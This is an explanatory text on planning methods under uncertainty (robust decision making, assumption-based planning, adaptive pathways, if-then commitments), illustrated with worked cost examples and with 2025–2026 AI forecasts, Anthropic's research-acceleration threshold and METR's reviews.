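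Sometimes planners can't agree on even a rough probability. For such cases, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed *robust decision making*. It looks for a strategy that does reasonably well in many futures, even if it isn't the best one in the most likely future. The steps are:

1. List the possible strategies, the main uncertainties and the results that matter, and build a model that connects them.
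2. Calculate how each strategy performs in many different futures, without first giving those futures probabilities.
3. Find the conditions in which the most promising strategies fail.
4. Change the strategies to deal with those conditions, and test them again.

Planners can compare strategies by *regret*, the difference between what a strategy costs in a given future and what the best available strategy would have cost. The table shows regret for the hospital group at three possible values for the chance of an incident.

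| Strategy | Cost if chance is 5% | Cost if 30% | Cost if 60% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Prepare now | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Wait for the signpost | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.7 |

Waiting has the smallest maximum regret. But if the signpost catches only 40 per cent of incidents, waiting costs 4.6 when the chance of an incident is 60 per cent, and its maximum regret rises to 1.9. Waiting therefore fails when incidents are likely and warnings are poor.

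The group could split its preparations instead of choosing between preparing fully and waiting. Suppose it spends 0.5 now on the slow parts and the remaining 1.0 only when the signpost appears. If the faster response this allows raises the share of incidents it catches in time from 40 to 80 per cent, its largest regret falls to about 0.5.

Even without probabilities, the method requires judgment, because someone has to choose the futures, and adding an extreme one can change which strategy has the smallest regret. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of uncertainties. Convergence Analysis says people can reason through about four to six uncertainties unaided. It describes a study of AI risk with more than 15 million combinations and one of EU competition law with 486, where the researchers gave up on combinations and examined the uncertainties largely one by one.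 A computer can test millions of futures, but only with a model of how each strategy performs in them, and nobody has a reliable model of how a testing law would affect AI incidents.

### Finding the assumptions behind a plan

*Assumption-based planning*, which RAND developed for the US Army, starts with an existing plan. The planner lists the plan's assumptions, then picks out those that are essential to it and could plausibly fail while it is in force. For each of these, the planner chooses a signpost, an event that would show the assumption is becoming more likely to fail. The planner also looks for *shaping actions*, which make the assumptions more likely to hold, and *hedging actions*, which limit the damage if they don't.

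The hospital group's contract rests on the assumption that its supplier's model will stay available. That assumption could fail, as it did for customers of two Anthropic models when export controls interrupted access for several weeks in the summer of 2026. A government proposal to widen those controls might be a signpost. As a shaping action, the group could insist on a contract that requires notice before any withdrawal. It could hedge by training some staff on a second model.

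This method suits long sequences because planners often assume an order of events without noticing. For example, someone who planned to improve cyber defences only once AI had sped up AI research assumed that the speed-up would come before dangerous hacking ability, but the hacking ability came first. A planner who had written that assumption down might also have chosen a signpost for hacking.

### Switching from one measure to the next

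Dutch researchers developed *adaptive pathways* largely for water management, where planners don't know how fast the sea will rise. The planner lists the available measures, works out the conditions in which each would stop being good enough, and maps which measures could follow which. The planner then takes only the first step, avoiding any that would block useful later ones, and decides in advance what will trigger the next.

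Suppose a regulator's staff can review 20 AI models a year, and companies currently submit five. Reviews will fall behind once submissions pass 20, and hiring and training more staff takes a year. The regulator therefore has to act before submissions reach the limit:

trigger = limit / growth during the lead time

If submissions double every year, the trigger is 20 / 2 = 10. If they quadruple, it is 20 / 4 = 5, so the regulator has to start hiring now. A trigger that gives enough warning when growth is slow can come too late if growth speeds up, so planners need to check the growth rate as well as the number of submissions.

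The regulator doesn't have to predict when submissions will reach 20, which helps when forecasters agree on the direction of AI progress but disagree by several years about its speed.

### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated action if a stated event occurs. People can agree on the action before they know whom it will hurt, which may be easier than agreeing in a crisis. For example, OpenAI promised to pause development if a model reaches a "critical" risk level without better controls.

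In 2025 a working group on AI policy in California called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", according to Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*. The group wrote in its draft that many companies had published thresholds that would trigger safety measures, but that only time would show whether there was real accountability behind them.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold in the company's July 2026 safety policy. Anthropic crosses it if it observes or expects AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating the work, rather than to more computing power or other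 inputs.

In its IPO filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Days later, METR published a study of how fast the company was progressing, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study or see the redacted parts.

The study estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. That range includes two, so planners can't tell from the scores alone whether Anthropic met the condition. A commitment should therefore state what happens when the evidence is close to the threshold. If failing to act would do much more harm than a false alarm, it makes sense to act before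 anyone is sure.

Warnings can also arrive late. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after 15 July, which was too late for anyone who needed three months to respond.

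Outside reviewers may find problems that a company misses. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey that formed part of the report's evidence.

Even a reviewer with good access may be unable to show the public why a warning is justified. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up could help others go faster.

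A distant forecast is easier to judge if it comes with intermediate predictions that people can check sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticises Anthropic for not giving any with its forecast of "powerful AI". It proposes a more precise version of the forecast and describes what would have to happen before 2027 for it to be likely.

In early 2026 AI Futures Project listed the figures it would track that year. In the AI 2027 scenario, by the end of 2026 AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast, the leading company would have $55 billion in annualised revenue, and AI would complete coding tasks about three working weeks long with 80 per cent success. The group expected that, even with these figures, it would be hard to be confident by the end of 2026 about whether AI would take over AI research in 2027.

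According to *AI #197*, OpenAI later suggested another measure, the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity may be easier to track than staff productivity, but a planner would need to know what level should trigger which action.

### Nineteen months of revised dates

AI Futures Project has been unusually open about its changes of mind, so planners can see how far a serious forecast moves. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, AI 2027, published in April 2025, predicted that coding agents would substantially speed up AI research in 2027 and that superintelligence would arrive by early 2028. These dates were earlier than the authors' median dates.

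Their forecasts then shifted to later dates during 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that their new model in December predicted the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their previous model had. Much of the change came about because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

Three months later, the dates moved back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the changes for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The November figures in the table are for a different milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", which is reached when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI.

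| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 model | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before the November update | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change was partly due to rapid improvement in new models. The forecasters also switched to a newer version of METR's time horizon, and Kokotajlo lowered the length of task that he thought an automated coder must be able to complete, from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that last change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

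In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. They felt "somewhat more confident" because their methods and evidence had improved. The METR report came out less than three months later.

After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR's researchers estimated that overall progress was running at about twice the historical rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used these figures to estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the group's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a figure that high by November.

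All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The estimated acceleration was five months ahead of AI 2027. In February, the group's closely related measure of how much AI was speeding up software research was progressing at only 17 per cent of the scenario's pace. A planner who had used the February pace multiplier to delay everything would have badly misjudged this part of the scenario.

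The new evidence still doesn't give a precise date for a superhuman AI researcher. The group's simpler extrapolations put it between July 2027 and mid-2028, while its full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The forecasters could not confidently explain why their earlier model had been wrong.

The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. He adds that, on public evidence, much of Anthropic's earlier acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

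Reacting to every revision can delay work. Suppose a government had approved an 18-month safety programme in December 2025, then cancelled it at once because forecasters had pushed their dates back by years. If it restarted the programme in November 2026, it would finish in May 2028 instead of June 2027.

### How often should a plan change?

Planners can commit in advance to regular reviews, perhaps every three months, and to extra reviews when a signpost appears. AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly updates but published its November forecast early because of the METR report.

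The longest safe interval between checks of a signpost is the warning time it gives minus the time needed to prepare. If a signpost usually appears four months before an incident and preparing takes one month, the planner has three months to notice it, so checking every six months would often be too late. When a measure takes a long time to put in place, the planner needs to review its forecast in full before the last date on which the measure can still be chosen.

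Between reviews, a new forecast matters only if it crosses a decision threshold. In the hospital example, the group should wait for the signpost at any probability between 6 and 38 per cent, so a change from 20 to 30 per cent needs no response. If abandoning the waiting plan to prepare at once costs 0.2, the probability has to reach about 44 per cent before the change is worthwhile. This margin stops the group from switching back and forth when forecasts move around 38 per cent.

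Before acting on a revised date, planners should find out why it changed. The forecaster may have new evidence, a new model or a different definition. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Forecasters also change their minds when they reconsider. One reader corrected a forecast they had posted in a discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), adding that the views involved weren't very stable. Averaging several independent forecasts reduces this kind of noise.

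Several forecast revisions may be based on the same evidence. In November, many forecasters moved their dates earlier after reading the METR report. Planners who treat each revision as separate confirmation would count that report many times.

Planners also benefit from identifying which step in a sequence the evidence concerns. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Planners using a conditional tree should therefore change the first probability more than the second.

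Waiting for official confirmation can be a mistake too. If forecasters expect next month's evidence to raise a probability, they should raise it now. In the hospital example, the signpost has a 35 per cent chance of moving the probability to 60 per cent and a 65 per cent chance of moving it to about 14 per cent, so the expected probability is still 30 per cent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR report shouldn't have surprised so many people. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast. By this argument, planners who changed course only in November had ignored earlier evidence.

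### Acting early on uncertain forecasts

The case for acting early is strongest when a measure has a long lead time and waiting could make the harm irreversible. California's working group argued that if the most extreme warnings about AI were right, inaction would be extremely harmful, and that the chance to set up effective rules might not last. Lifland and colleagues think it is urgent to pause or slow development of the most advanced AI, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Such an agreement probably has a very long lead time, so governments can't safely wait until AI has taken over AI research to start negotiating.

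However, forecasts that shift by several years within a year look like a weak basis for restricting a whole industry. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that even most people who worry about extreme risks think those risks are probably years away, not months. It also notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation. Naam argues that people should base their expectations on how AI performs in real work, not on benchmarks, and that Anthropic should publish the evidence needed to judge its claims.

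The cost of a measure determines how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose preparing would reduce the cost of an incident by 8 units, and forecasters' estimates of the incident's probability range from 10 to 60 per cent. The expected saving then ranges from 0.8 to 4.8 units, so the uncertainty affects the decision only if preparing costs between those two amounts.

| Cost of the measure | Worth it if probability is above | Decision |
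|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | Adopt it, whichever forecaster is right |
| 1.5 | 19% | Depends on the forecast |
| 6 | 75% | Reject it, whichever forecaster is right |

Unreliable forecasts are a good reason to avoid expensive measures with modest benefits, but not to avoid cheap preparation. Planners who do nothing are also relying on a forecast, namely that an incident is unlikely or will leave enough time to respond.

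The calculation is less helpful for catastrophes. If a measure that costs 6 would prevent a loss of 1,000, it is worth adopting at any probability above 0.6 per cent. The decision may then depend on whether the true figure is 0.1 or 1 per cent, and no forecaster has a track record that could show which is right. It therefore makes sense to look first for measures that keep later choices open, such as the tools for slowing AI that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for. Better monitoring and outside access to evidence would also make a later decision easier, though neither would stop a dangerous model by itself.

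A measure aimed at an early date can also fail if events are slow. After the METR report, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, lower than AI Futures Project did. He argued against plans that assume the crucial events will come after 2027, and equally against plans that depend on them happening in 2027 and have no fallback if they take longer.

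An AI safety organisation that spends all its money by the end of 2027, for instance, would have none left if the critical decisions came in 2030. If it saved most of its money for the 2030s, it might miss the period when it could have the most influence. It could instead fund urgent work and projects with long lead times now, keep enough in reserve to operate for several more years, and decide in advance which signposts would lead it to spend that reserve sooner.
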